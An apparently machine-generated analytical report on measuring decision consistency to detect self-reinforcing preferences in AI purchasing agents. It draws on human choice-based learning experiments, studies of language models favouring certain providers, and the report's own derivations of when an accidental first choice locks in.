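# Decision consistency in repeated choices as a sign of self-reinforcing preferences in AI agents

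## The question and the concepts it needs

Decision consistency is the degree to which someone makes the same choice when repeatedly given the same options. Psychologists use it to study how choosing affects liking. People sometimes come to prefer an option because they chose it, and their later decisions then become more consistent. Anyone with a log of an AI agent's actions could compute a similar statistic, which might reveal that the agent is becoming more likely to repeat certain actions because it took them before. No published study appears to have tried this on an agent in real use, so the evidence comes from experiments on people and language models, and from analysis.

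Suppose an AI agent buys cloud services for a company. Whenever a team needs storage or computing power, the agent compares suppliers and places an order. It has picked the same supplier forty times in a row. The supplier may be better, for instance cheaper or more dependable. Or the agent may have favoured that supplier since its training, before it bought anything. Or each purchase may have made the agent more likely to choose that supplier again.

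The order log could look identical in all three cases, but the operator should respond differently to each. If the agent keeps choosing a supplier because it is better, the operator doesn't need to do anything. If the agent has a leaning from training, it is present on the first day, so a test before deployment can find it, and the operator can try a different instruction or a different model. If each purchase makes the agent more likely to choose the same supplier again, a first-day test finds nothing, because the agent starts out more or less indifferent. Only in this case can an accidental first choice become a lasting one by shaping the next thirty-nine orders.

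Accidental first choices do seem to happen. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents buy from other agents, the buyers mostly took the first acceptable offer, and later offers often won between 0 and 7 percent of the time. A supplier whose system answered a moment sooner would get the order. (If the same supplier always answers first, it would get all forty orders, with no effect of one purchase on the next.)

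An agent with no memory of its earlier picks can also produce long runs of identical picks. The benchmarking company Amplifying tested Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026). The testers gave it four small software projects and made requests such as "add caching" without naming a product. They reset everything between prompts, so no pick could have influenced another. The model still chose GitHub Actions in all 55 of its picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe in all 21 of its picks for payments. Amplifying sells such benchmarks to software vendors, which is a reason to read its commentary with some care, but the counts are enough for the point here.

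Those counts don't show whether a product is better or just favoured. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two in *The Invisible Hand*. They had seven language models, all now well behind the frontier, write code for 30 kinds of task. At least five services from different providers could handle each kind. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6 percent of its answers. The models also sometimes replaced a service already in the user's code. In one case, a researcher wanted help with a bug, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced the program's open-source speech service with a paid Google one, which is hard to interpret as a judgement of quality.

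The published test most similar to the cloud buyer is a coding test in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). Each agent wrote a ten-file project. The first file needed a cloud service, and four later files needed unrelated services that any of several providers could supply. When Gemini 2.5 Flash picked Google in the first file, Google's services persisted into the unrelated files at a rate of 90.3 percent. Gemini leaned towards Google anyway, so the result for Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model from Alibaba, is perhaps more interesting. Qwen picked Alibaba's services in the first file only 4.5 percent of the time, but when it did, they persisted at a rate of 77.8 percent.

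A weak leaning at the start and strong persistence afterwards could mean that early choices reinforced themselves. The same pattern could also arise if the few projects that began with Alibaba were unusual, and whatever favoured Alibaba in the first file also favoured it in later ones. Staying with one provider within a project can also be sensible, since it means fewer accounts and passwords to manage. Catal and colleagues say that their figures describe the code and do not establish a cause. Establishing one would require changing the first choice while keeping everything else the same.

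### Agents, policies and preferences

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by acting, seeing the result and acting again. Most current agents are built around a language model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives standing instructions and a task, and replies with a tool call, a structured request to software such as a search function or an order form. The model reads the tool's result, then either calls another tool or gives its final answer.

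An agent's policy is its rule for turning a situation into an action. In a language model, the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, encode this rule. The model receives its situation as context, the text available to it when it acts: the instructions, the tool results and usually a record of its earlier actions.

A model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so buying repeatedly from a supplier does not change them. They change when the developer trains and releases a new version, and choices can then shift abruptly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents shop on a mock retail site and compared a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. After the update, sales shifted between products and the model's position preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top.

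If the model's weights don't change, a past order can affect a new one only by leaving something for the model to read. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, distinguishes several ways this could happen: through the conversation so far, stored memories, saved procedures, lasting changes in the outside world, and credentials that outlive the task they were meant for. It recommends reporting each separately, because "long-term agent" could mean any of them. If a cloud-buying agent starts every order with a blank context and its tools keep no trace of past orders, it cannot be reinforcing its own choices, even if it picks the same supplier four hundred times.

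In this report, a preference is a tendency to choose one option over another when both are available, whether or not the agent has feelings about them. A fixed preference is one that past choices do not alter. A self-reinforcing preference grows stronger because the agent acted on it, not because the action turned out well. If an agent rates a supplier higher because its first order arrived on time, that is not self-reinforcement, because the agent has learned from an outcome, as a buyer should.

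When people choose an option, the choice itself can make them prefer it more and become more likely to choose it again. Psychologists call this choice-based learning. Nakao, Kanayama and colleagues (2016), in *Post-response βγ power predicts the degree of choice-based learning*, looked for it by testing whether decisions were more consistent in the second half of a series than in the first. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, propose a model in which preferences shift to fit past choices, which makes related options more attractive too. If an AI agent that buys cloud services worked this way, it might find a supplier's databases more attractive after buying only its storage. It is an open question whether a language model with fixed weights does anything comparable, and how far human habits are a useful guide to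 it.

### How strictly choices follow values

Models of choice usually give each option a number, its value, and then need a rule to turn values into choices. The standard one is the softmax rule. For two options A and B with values V_A and V_B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(V_A - V_B)))

The inverse temperature, b, sets how strictly choices follow values. At b = 0, values have no effect and both options are equally likely. When b is large, an option with even a slightly higher value is chosen nearly every time. Zhu, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change*, use this rule to model how people choose between abstract shapes.

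Suppose the cloud buyer values supplier A at 0.2 more than supplier B. With b = 2.5, the product b(V_A - V_B) is 0.5, and the agent picks A with probability 0.62. With b = 10, the product is 2 and the probability is 0.88. The agent picks A more consistently with the higher b, although it values A no more than before.

Preferences are hard to infer from a log of choices because b and the value gap enter the formula only as a product. A gap of 0.8 with b = 2.5 also gives a probability of 0.88. An agent that drifts from 62 to 88 percent over a year may have come to value A more, or it may have become less random, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. The 2016 study of choice-based learning notes that its own measure has this problem, since people's decisions may become less noisy with practice while their preferences stay the same. *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard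 Choices* cites theories that predict this fall in noise as people gain experience with a task.

Under this rule, forty identical picks are unlikely unless the product of b and the gap is large. If each pick is independent and goes to A with probability 0.88, the chance of forty A's in a row is about 0.6 percent. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the probability on each pick has to be about 0.983, which requires a product of roughly 4. An unbroken run therefore points to a wide gap, a high b or a gap that grew during the run.

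Allouah and colleagues fitted an eight-product version of the rule to the choices of real shopping agents. Such a fit cannot separate b from the values, so each coefficient is b multiplied by a value. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for a place in the top row was 1.22. If two products differ only in that one is in the top row, the formula predicts that the agent will choose that one 77 percent of the time.

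Language models have their own temperature setting, which is easily confused with 1/b. It controls how randomly the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), and a purchase may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool results. A setting of zero therefore doesn't guarantee identical purchases. According to *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026), agents can behave differently even with deterministic settings and the same interaction history, because of rounding in the arithmetic and differences between machines.

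### One run and many runs

Research on AI agents mostly uses "consistency" to mean agreement between separate runs of the same task, rather than between choices made in a row. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give an agent the same task several times from scratch and measure whether the runs agree. For outcomes, they score each task as (2p - 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They also compare the actions taken in each run, as does Yagubyan, who ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between Yagubyan's runs was 0.87 for which tools were called and in what order, and 0.69 for the details passed to those tools.

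Choice-based learning concerns persistence within a single run, where the agent's earlier choices can influence later ones. Consistency within runs can be high even when agreement between runs is low. Suppose a hundred copies of the cloud buyer each start with an empty record. If they share a strong fixed preference, every copy is steady and nearly all of them buy from the same supplier. If they start out indifferent and each purchase strengthens the preference for its supplier, every copy may still become steady, but about half will settle on A and half on B.

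Runs can also agree with each other even when no agent repeats its previous move. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of simple games with two possible moves. When Qwen 2.5 7B played without exchanging messages, 91.5 percent of its runs switched moves at every opportunity. Two such runs that open with the same move agree in every round, though neither plays the same move twice in a row. A steady average does not show that agents repeat their moves either, because, as Lorè and colleagues point out, the overall share of a move can stay constant while every agent switches back and forth. The alternation may not occur in the far larger models that companies would trust with a purchasing budget, but the point about averages still applies to them because it follows from arithmetic.

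### Choices with and without a correct answer

Psychologists also separate decisions by whether a correct answer exists. Nakao, Ohira and Northoff (2012), in *Distinction between Externally vs. Internally Guided Decision-Making*, call a decision externally guided when circumstances determine the right answer, even if the person can't be sure of it in advance. Examples include judging whether "dentist" or "comedian" is the longer word and betting on which of two symbols will win. A decision is internally guided when nothing outside the person determines the answer, as when someone judges whether they would do better as a dancer or a chemist. Zhu, Katahira and colleagues (2024), in *Externally Provided Rewards Increase Internal Preference*, make the same distinction between criteria from the environment, such as money, and a person's own values and beliefs.

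For an agent, "internally guided" can only mean that the task leaves the choice open. The shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues include both open choices and choices with a right answer. In some trials, one product was identical to the rest except for a slightly better rating, which made it the right answer. When its advantage was 0.1 stars, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7 percent of the time. In other trials, the products differed in many ways at once, and the instructions asked only for something that would suit a typical person.

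Real purchases tend to combine choices that have a correct answer with choices among equivalent options. The company's requirements and the price rule out some suppliers, leaving two or three that would all do. Where there is a correct answer, an agent that picks the same supplier forty times may be right every time, and the operator can check. If the remaining suppliers are equivalent, quality can't explain the repetition, but a fixed preference still can. The language models in *BiasBusters* (2025) favoured some tools over others that did the same job. Rewording the instructions changed which tools they favoured, but the choices remained uneven.

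## How decision consistency is measured in people

Someone who would like to be a lawyer may still turn the job down if the alternative is being a doctor, so we can learn little from a single choice about whether choosing has changed a person's preferences. Older experiments asked people to rate items before and after one choice, but this method can show a change in preference where none occurred. In a 2016 study, Nakao and colleagues instead had people choose repeatedly among the same items and calculated a decision consistency score, which doesn't require ratings.

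### Computing the score

In each trial, a person sees two items and picks one. Each time an item reappears, the researcher checks whether the person chose or rejected it and compares this with the last time it appeared, regardless of how many trials came between. The comparison counts as consistent if the person chose the item both times or rejected it both times. An item's rate is the share of its comparisons that are consistent, and the person's score is the average rate over all items.

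For example, in five trials with three items, a person might pick A over B, C over B, A over C, B over C, and then A over B again.

| Item | Trials | What the person did | Consistent comparisons | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5 | chose, chose, chose | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 5 | rejected, rejected, chose, rejected | 1 of 3 | 1/3 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | chose, rejected, rejected | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |

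The score is (1 + 1/3 + 1/2)/3, or 0.61. Pooling all seven comparisons would give 4/7, or 0.57, because B would count for more than A. The choice of method hardly matters if every item appears equally often, but it could matter in a purchasing log where one supplier is on every shortlist and another appears only twice.

An inconsistent comparison doesn't necessarily mean the person changed their mind. The person chose C over B and then A over C, as someone who likes A best, then C, then B would. Only the fourth choice breaks that ranking. If the person had picked C there, all five choices would have fitted the ranking, but the score would still have been only 0.67.

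Nakao and colleagues calculated the score separately for each half of the series and subtracted the first half's score from the second's. Choice-based learning should make this difference positive. In their simulations, consistency rose when the chooser learned from its own choices and stayed the same otherwise. A positive difference doesn't show whether the chosen items gained value or the rejected ones lost it.

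### The experiment with occupations

The participants were 24 students at Hiroshima University, aged 18 to 21. They saw pairs drawn from a list of 28 occupations and did two tasks. In the preference task, they said which occupation they would rather do. In the salary task, they said which one pays more on average, which can be checked against Japanese government statistics. Each task had 112 random pairs, with each occupation appearing eight times.

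The students got no feedback on their salary judgements. With feedback, a student who learned that lawyers earn more would have a good reason to pick "lawyer" next time, and the score would rise without any choice-based learning. The students also seem to have treated the tasks as different questions. Their preferences followed their earlier ratings of the occupations more closely than their salary judgements did, and their salary judgements followed the official figures more closely than their preferences did.

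Consistency was higher in the second half than in the first (F(1,23) = 8.20, p = 0.009). The effect was modest, with the difference between halves accounting for roughly 5 percent of the variation in scores. The rise did not differ detectably between the two tasks (p = 0.97). As Nakao and colleagues had predicted, the students became more consistent about facts they couldn't check as well as about their own tastes. The same rise would occur if their answers had only become less noisy.

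Nakao and colleagues also calculated a trial-by-trial version of the score, which rose only in the preference task. They suggest that learning is more robust for preferences, and that the random pairings hid it in the salary task because each value of the trial-level score is based on fewer choices. They may be right, but random pairing adds noise to both tasks and the main score showed no sign of a difference between them, so I would put little weight on this result alone.

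A better reason to think the tasks differ comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Earlier studies had found that fast rhythms near the front of the head grow stronger a few hundred milliseconds after someone learns that they have won a reward. Nakao and colleagues looked for similar activity just after the students pressed the button to choose, although nobody was rewarding them. In the preference task, students with stronger rhythms at 25 to 40 cycles per second, about 400 milliseconds after the button press, later had a larger rise in consistency. The researchers found no such correlation in the salary task.

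They then split the students into two groups of 12 by the strength of this activity. Preferences became more consistent only in the group with stronger activity (p = 0.004), and the two groups' changes differed significantly (p = 0.002). This comparison mostly repeats the earlier result. The researchers chose that time and frequency because activity there went with a rise in consistency, and then used the same activity to divide the students.

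The group with stronger activity also started slightly less consistent than the other (p = 0.09), which left it more room to rise. But a low start alone wouldn't explain why it finished slightly more consistent (p = 0.06). Each group had only 12 people, and a correlation that is significant in one task but not in the other doesn't establish that the tasks differ. Nakao and colleagues also caution that they can't conclude the activity reflects a reward, because they never varied any reward in the preference task.

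Some of the apparent support is not independent. *Why is the environment important for decision making* (Naruse, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the preference data from the same 24 students, and Nakao was a co-author. It compared each occupation's first appearance with its second, its second with its third and so on, and found that consistency rose overall as the trials went on. The paper's measure of each student's change is also biased upwards, because it subtracts consistency in the first comparison from the highest consistency in the six later ones. For a student whose tastes never changed, chance alone would produce a rise of around 0.1.

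*Association between long-range temporal correlations in intrinsic EEG activity and subjective sense of identity* (Sugimura and colleagues, 2021) summarises a later experiment by Nakao's group that measured how consistent people were overall, not how much they changed. People whose resting brain rhythms were less random over time chose more consistently between occupations, and the group concluded that these people's internal standards contained less noise. The researchers who devised the measure therefore did not take a high score by itself as a sign of learning.

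### What the score can reach

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what different kinds of chooser would get. The limits below are this report's own calculation and assume many items, paired at random.

Someone who picks at random repeats an item's last result half the time, so their score is 1/2 on average.

Someone with a strict ranking who never makes a mistake has an expected score of 2/3 if an item faces different opponents at two successive appearances. The item is equally likely to be the best, the middle or the worst of the three. If it is the best, the person chooses it both times, and if it is the worst, they reject it both times. If it is in the middle, they choose it over one opponent but not the other. With 28 items, the same opponent comes back by chance one time in 27, and the result then always repeats. This raises the expected score to 0.68.

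No other fixed preference can do better on average. Let p be the probability that the person chooses a given item against a random opponent. The item's expected rate is

p² + (1 - p)² = 1/2 + 2(p - 1/2)²

Every trial has one winner and one loser, so p averages 1/2 over the items, and the expected score is 1/2 plus twice the variance of p. A strict ranking spreads p evenly between 0 and 1, which is the widest spread possible because the top items are also paired with each other and can't all win. The variance is then 1/12, so the expected score is again 2/3. Noise or circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) narrow the spread and lower the score.

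A chooser with no lasting preferences can score higher than this if it remembers only whether it last chose or rejected each item. It picks an item it last chose over one it last rejected, and picks at random if both have the same history. Every trial leaves one item chosen and one rejected, so at any moment about half the items are in each state. Half of the random pairs then contain one of each, and both items repeat their last result. In the other half, one item repeats and the other switches. The score is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2, or about 3/4.

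This chooser switches between choosing and rejecting an item about once every four appearances, but it still scores higher than a person with completely fixed preferences. In a design like Nakao's, an average score clearly above 0.68 would therefore be evidence that past choices affect later ones, because fixed preferences can't produce a higher average than that, even without noise. A lower score wouldn't rule out such an effect, because the score can be anywhere from 1/2 upwards if reinforcement is weak or choices follow values only loosely.

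The change in consistency can also miss self-reinforcement that happens quickly. The chooser that goes by the last result reaches a consistency of about 3/4 almost as soon as items start to reappear, so the two halves of its series score nearly the same. The change is better for detecting preferences that build up slowly over the series.

Even then, going from complete indifference to a strict ranking of 28 occupations would raise a student's score by only 0.18. Each half of the series gives about 84 comparisons per student and task. By a rough estimate, chance alone moves a student's score by about 0.05 in each half, and the change between halves by about 0.08. Averaging over 24 students brings the noise in that change below 0.02, which is low enough to detect a fairly small rise in the group. But one student's result means very little, and much the same would be true of a single log of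 112 choices from one AI agent.

All these limits hold only if the opponents change. If the same two items appear every time, anyone with a strict preference scores 1, and so does the chooser that goes by the last result. The cloud-buying agent that picked the same supplier forty times is in this situation, assuming it always had the same alternative. It scores 1 in both the first and last twenty orders, so its change in consistency is zero, whatever caused it to keep picking that supplier.

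If the agent instead drifted from choosing the supplier 62 percent of the time to 88 percent, its expected score would rise from 0.53 to 0.79. The change would be visible this time, but its cause would be just as unclear.

Longer menus also raise the score, because repeated rejections of the same option count as consistent. An agent that picks at random among the same five suppliers rejects each of them most of the time, so its expected score is 0.68.

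### Whether more consistent choices are better ones

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, took roughly the view that people become more consistent because they are working out what they like. In one experiment, 84 students made 45 choices between unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. After each choice, they heard the noise they had picked. At the end they rated all ten noises, and the researchers counted how often each student's earlier choices had gone against these ratings.

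These violations became rarer in most conditions. Among students who had listened to sample noises beforehand without choosing between them, the rate fell from 0.35 in the first nine choices to 0.21 in the last nine. But the students were learning what the noises sounded like, so the fall can't be attributed to choosing alone. Using the final ratings as the standard is also a problem, because if someone's tastes drift over the session, their late choices will agree better with those ratings even if their tastes aren't becoming more stable.

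Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) avoided both problems in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*. People chose between pairs of gambles without seeing any results along the way. The researchers compared each choice with the same person's choices from the same pair at other times. At the end, the computer picked one trial at random and played out the chosen gamble for real money, so people had a reason to choose carefully on every trial.

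In the first experiment, 155 people went through the same set of pairs four times. On average, two choices from the same pair matched 80.7 percent of the time. In the second, 28 people went through a different set twelve times, over three days within a week, and their choices matched 76.0 percent of the time. Because the pairs stay the same, the maximum is 100 percent, so these figures shouldn't be compared with the 0.68 for random pairings. Choices grew more consistent with repetition in both experiments, although in the first most of the increase came early. A 2001 study by Hey, which repeated its gambles five times, also found that consistency generally rose, with large differences between people.

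Spicer and colleagues then checked whether people were getting better at choosing, using the simple standard of expected value, which is the average payout weighted by probability. For example, a gamble with equal chances of £1 and £5 has an expected value of £3. In the first experiment, the rate at which people chose the gamble with the higher expected value fell by about 1.7 percentage points per round. In the second, the rate did not change reliably.

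Someone who dislikes risk can sensibly turn down the option with the higher expected value, so the researchers also fitted each person a utility curve, in which an extra pound can count for less as the sums get larger. Choices didn't reliably move towards the predictions of these curves either.

People's choices became more cautious over the rounds. In the first experiment, they increasingly picked the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst payout. In the second, where the worst payouts differed between gambles, they increasingly picked the one whose worst payout was less bad, though this shift was only about 0.3 percentage points per round. Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have come to rely on simple rules that save effort, or may have preferred such rules all along and applied them more reliably with practice. They say these explanations need further testing.

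This result suggests that an AI agent whose purchases become more consistent over time may not be settling on the best supplier. It is weaker evidence for choice-based learning. A slight initial preference for safety could have grown because each cautious choice made the next one more likely, or people could have developed a habit of looking only at the worst payout. These experiments can't separate the two explanations because everyone chose every time. That would take a comparison group who studied the same gambles equally often without choosing between them.

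## How a choice can reinforce itself

If one cautious choice makes the next more likely, something about the person must change between the two choices. Akaishi, Umeda and colleagues suggested what that change might be in a study of perception published in *Neuron* in 2014. People judged which of two directions moving dots were heading in. When the display was ambiguous, they tended to repeat their previous answer, although nobody had told them whether it was right. This tendency built up over several trials.

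Badman, Hills and Akaishi (2020), in *Multiscale Computation and Dynamic Attention in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the model that best explained these answers. It keeps a running "choice estimate", E, and updates it after every answer:

new E = E + a(C - E)

C is 1 if the person answered "right" and -1 if they answered "left". The learning rate, a, is between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate, E, moves. On the next trial, the model multiplies E by a weight and adds the result to the evidence on the screen. Someone who has just answered "right" several times has an estimate close to 1, so they need less evidence to answer "right" again.

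Models of reward learning use the same rule with the reward in place of C. A person who follows the version with C and gets no feedback is learning as if each of their answers had been correct.

Akaishi and colleagues also found more repetition after weak evidence than after strong evidence, and they concluded that an answer based on weak evidence moves the estimate further. Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020), in *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, explain the pattern differently. They had 34 people compare dot displays over 1,440 trials each, and separated the effect of the previous answer from the effect of the previous display. People leaned towards their previous answer, especially if they had been quick or confident, but they also leaned away from what the previous display had shown, especially if it had been clear. After strong evidence, the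 second effect hides much of the first, so people repeat their answers less often.

The two effects nearly cancelled out. The estimated chance of repeating an answer on an ambiguous trial was 50.6 percent, indistinguishable from chance. But once Bosch and colleagues accounted for the previous display, 31 of the 34 people tended to repeat their previous answer. The average tendency was strong enough to produce about 56 percent repetition if nothing else favoured either answer. So a repetition rate near chance doesn't rule out that choices affect later ones.

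### The learning rule for preferences

The simulations of decision consistency by Nakao and colleagues used a version of this model for preferences. Each option has a value, V, between 0 and 1. After a choice, the value of the chosen option moves towards 1 and the value of the rejected option moves towards 0:

chosen option: new V = V + a(1 - V)

rejected option: new V = V + a(0 - V)

The softmax rule then turns the values into the probability of the next choice. Suppose the cloud buyer always compares the same two suppliers, both start at 0.5, a is 0.2 and b is 5. The first order is a coin flip. If it happens to go to A, and the next two do as well, the values change as follows:

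| Orders placed with A | V_A | V_B | Chance that the next order goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The agent has learned nothing about either supplier, but after three orders it is about as committed to A as it would be if A were much better. By the same calculation, an agent like this has about a 39 percent chance of placing all of its first forty orders with the same supplier, compared with about 1 in 550 billion for an agent that stays indifferent.

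When a single pair is repeated, this model is the same as the moving-dots model, because the gap between the two values, V_A - V_B, changes after each choice exactly as the choice estimate E does.

### When a small lead keeps growing

Whether an accidental first choice turns into a lasting preference depends mainly on b. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

Take the same pair again, with both values starting at 0.5. The two values always add up to 1, so it is enough to follow the value of A, written V. Let P be the probability of choosing A. With probability P, V goes up by a(1 - V), and otherwise it goes down by aV. The expected change is therefore

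P × a(1 - V) - (1 - P) × aV = a(P - V)

V tends to rise when P is above V, and to fall when P is below it. When V is 0.5, P is also 0.5, so V has no tendency to move in either direction. But the first choice always moves V away from 0.5. Near that point, the softmax curve has a slope of b/2, so raising V by 0.01 raises P by 0.005 × b. If b is greater than 2, P rises by more than V did and the lead tends to grow. If b is less than 2, P rises by less and the lead tends to fade.

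The learning rate doesn't affect this threshold. It only affects how quickly the agent moves towards or away from the even state and how much a single choice can disturb that state.

Above the threshold, the lead grows until P and V are equal again. With b = 2.5, this happens when the agent picks its favourite about 86 percent of the time, and with b = 5, about 99 percent. These are averages, so an unlucky sequence can still undo a lead. With b = 5 and a = 0.2, picking the other option three times in a row would almost erase a settled agent's lead, but the chance of this at any given point is less than 1 in 10,000.

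Below the threshold, choices still come in longer streaks than coin flips do, but neither option dominates permanently. *Adaptive History Biases Result from Confidence-Weighted Accumulation of past Choices* (Braun, Urai and Donner, 2018) shows one person judging moving dots who gave the same answer eight times and then the other answer five times, although the direction of the dots varied randomly. Weak reinforcement would produce streaks that end, but so would strong reinforcement if clear evidence sometimes overrode it. We therefore can't determine b from the streak alone.

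The threshold rises with the number of options. When n options are paired at random, the even state becomes unstable when b exceeds 4(n - 1)/n, which is 2 for two options and about 3.7 for 15. If all n options are offered every time, b has to exceed n. A cloud buyer that always sees five suppliers would need a b above 5 for a tiny lead to grow.

Lasting lock-in also requires rejected options to lose value. Suppose only the chosen option's value changes. After a run of choices, A's value is close to 1, while B's is still 0.5. With b = 5, the agent then picks B about 8 percent of the time, and each time B's value goes up. Since neither value goes down, both eventually approach 1 and the agent becomes indifferent again. If only the values of rejected options change, both approach 0 and the agent also becomes indifferent.

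Other rules can produce lock-in. *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard Choices* simulated an agent that repeatedly adjusts itself so that its 20 most recent choices look as unsurprising as possible. Rewards had no weight in the model, and agents started with no clear preference between two actions. In all forty long runs, the agent stopped choosing one of the actions, after about 160 steps on average. The action that remained varied between runs. With a memory of 40 choices instead of 20, lock-in still occurred but took about 450 steps.

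### Testing the rule on people's choices

These calculations show what would happen if people or agents followed the rule, but not whether they do. Zhu and colleagues were the first to fit the rule to people's preference choices. They used 15 unfamiliar abstract shapes rather than occupations, because most people already have opinions about being a doctor. Each of 48 students saw all 105 possible pairs once and chose the shape they preferred in each pair, so every student saw each shape 14 times.

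The study compared four versions of the rule. In one, only the chosen shape's value changed, and in another, only the rejected shape's did. Both values changed in the other two versions, at the same rate in one and at different rates in the other. A fifth model, the control, had no adjustable settings and predicted choices from how often the student had chosen each shape so far.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds 2 points for every adjustable setting, so lower is better. The version in which both values changed at the same rate had an average AIC of 115.1, compared with 149.2 for the control. It also gave the students' actual choices a typical probability of 59 percent, compared with 49 percent for the control.

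The control is a very weak comparison, though. A model that gave every choice a probability of 50 percent would have an AIC of 145.6, so the control did worse than guessing. This is odd, because anyone who consistently favours certain shapes should tend to pick shapes they have often picked before, whether from reinforcement or taste. The learning model beat guessing by about 30 AIC points, which is a better reason to think that it captured a real pattern in the choices.

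A more serious problem is that all five models assumed the students started out liking every shape equally. None gave the shapes fixed but unequal values. Suppose a student has always liked rounded shapes and this preference never changes. They will keep choosing rounded shapes, and the learning rule will raise the value of those shapes after each choice. The rule is a running average of how often someone has recently chosen an option, so it can predict this student's choices quite well even though choosing hasn't changed their preferences.

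Zhu and colleagues used unfamiliar shapes because unequal starting preferences can distort estimates of the learning rate. But unfamiliar shapes may not be equally attractive. The better fit therefore shows that past choices help to predict later ones, but not that they cause them. A fairer comparison model would give each shape its own constant value. This would need 14 adjustable values per student (one shape can serve as the zero point), adding a penalty of 28 AIC points per student, so the model might still score worse, but we can't tell without the comparison.

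The study tested one alternative explanation from the previous sections, that people's choices become less noisy with practice. The researchers built a version of the learning model in which b grew with experience, and it fitted worse, with a typical probability of 54 percent. But their formula only allowed b to rise above 1 after a shape had appeared about ten times, so for most of the session this version had to treat choices as close to random. We can therefore learn little from its poor fit about a student whose choices started fairly consistent and became slightly more so.

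When the researchers simulated choices from a model in which only one of the two values changed, the control model often fitted best, so the fits could not reliably identify that kind of change. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the values of chosen and rejected shapes changed at different rates. The version with one shared rate best described about 60 percent of individual students.

After the choices, the students rated how much they liked each shape on a five-point scale. The ratings had no detectable relationship with how often they had chosen the shapes (p = 0.69). If the values in the model measured liking, the shapes with the highest values should have received the best ratings. Zhu and colleagues point out that ratings are noisy and that choosing among the same shapes many times may widen the gap between ratings and choices. Another possibility is that repeated choosing makes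 people more likely to pick a shape without making them like it more.

### Repetition without a change in value

Someone who always orders coffee may keep doing so without thinking more highly of coffee each time. Modellers represent this with a choice trace, T, which records how often and how recently someone took each action. Its update has the same form as the rule above, with its own learning rate, k:

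chosen option: new T = T + k(1 - T)

rejected option: new T = T + k(0 - T)

The value of each option, now written Q, changes only in response to outcomes. The choice depends on the sum of the two:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(-b(Q_A + T_A - Q_B - T_B)))

If people never learn how their choices turned out, Q doesn't change. If all options also start out equal, the choice-trace model predicts exactly the same choices as choice-based learning, so the shapes experiment can't distinguish between the two models, however many students take part. To tell them apart, researchers need outcomes, ratings or some other evidence of what people think an option is worth.

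*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) describes a task in which people chose between symbols for small cash rewards. In one version, they learned about two separate pairs. In the first pair, A paid out about 70 percent of the time and B about 50 percent. In the second, C also paid out about 70 percent of the time, but D only about 20 percent. After 60 choices and a short break, people chose between A and C, which were equally good but had never appeared together. Of 94 people, 73 percent picked C.

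One explanation is that people remember how much better an option was than the other option in its pair, and C had the larger advantage. But C was also easier to identify as the better of its pair, so people had chosen it more often. An experiment separated these explanations by showing A's pair 50 times and C's pair 30 times, with D now paying out 40 percent of the time. C still had the larger advantage, but people chose A more often during learning because they saw it more. When they later had to choose between A and C, 71 percent of 49 people picked A (p = 0.004).

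This is good evidence against the idea that people only remember how an option compared with the one it was paired with. It is less clear that the act of choosing caused the preference for A. The screen showed the outcomes of both symbols after every choice, so people had also seen 50 of A's outcomes and only 30 of C's. They may have preferred A because they were surer of what it paid. In the probability tasks where Wagner and colleagues collected ratings, people did agree more closely about the payout rates of symbols they had chosen more often.

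In another task, one symbol paid out 76 percent of the time and a symbol from another pair paid out 60 percent. The researchers arranged the early outcomes to make the better symbol harder to recognise, and people chose the two about equally often during learning. When 30 of them then had to choose between the two, they split evenly. In a second group of 29 people, who didn't see the misleading outcomes, 83 percent picked the better symbol. The result fits a choice trace, but the misleading outcomes could also have lowered people's estimates of the better symbol's value.

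The modelling covered 15 datasets, six of them from earlier studies, with about 700 people in total. A model that combined learning from rewards with a choice trace fitted best in 12 of the 15 datasets and second best in the other three. But in the task with 50 and 30 repetitions, it was the best model for only 43 percent of people, while 35 percent were better described by the model that compares an option with its neighbour, so people may differ in how strongly repetition affects them.

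A choice trace can also keep someone with an option they know is worse. Suppose an agent follows this model with b = 5 and k = 0.2, and has settled on supplier A. It has correctly learned that supplier B succeeds 20 percentage points more often. By this report's calculation, the agent will still pick A about 98 percent of the time, until a few stray orders for B fall close together.

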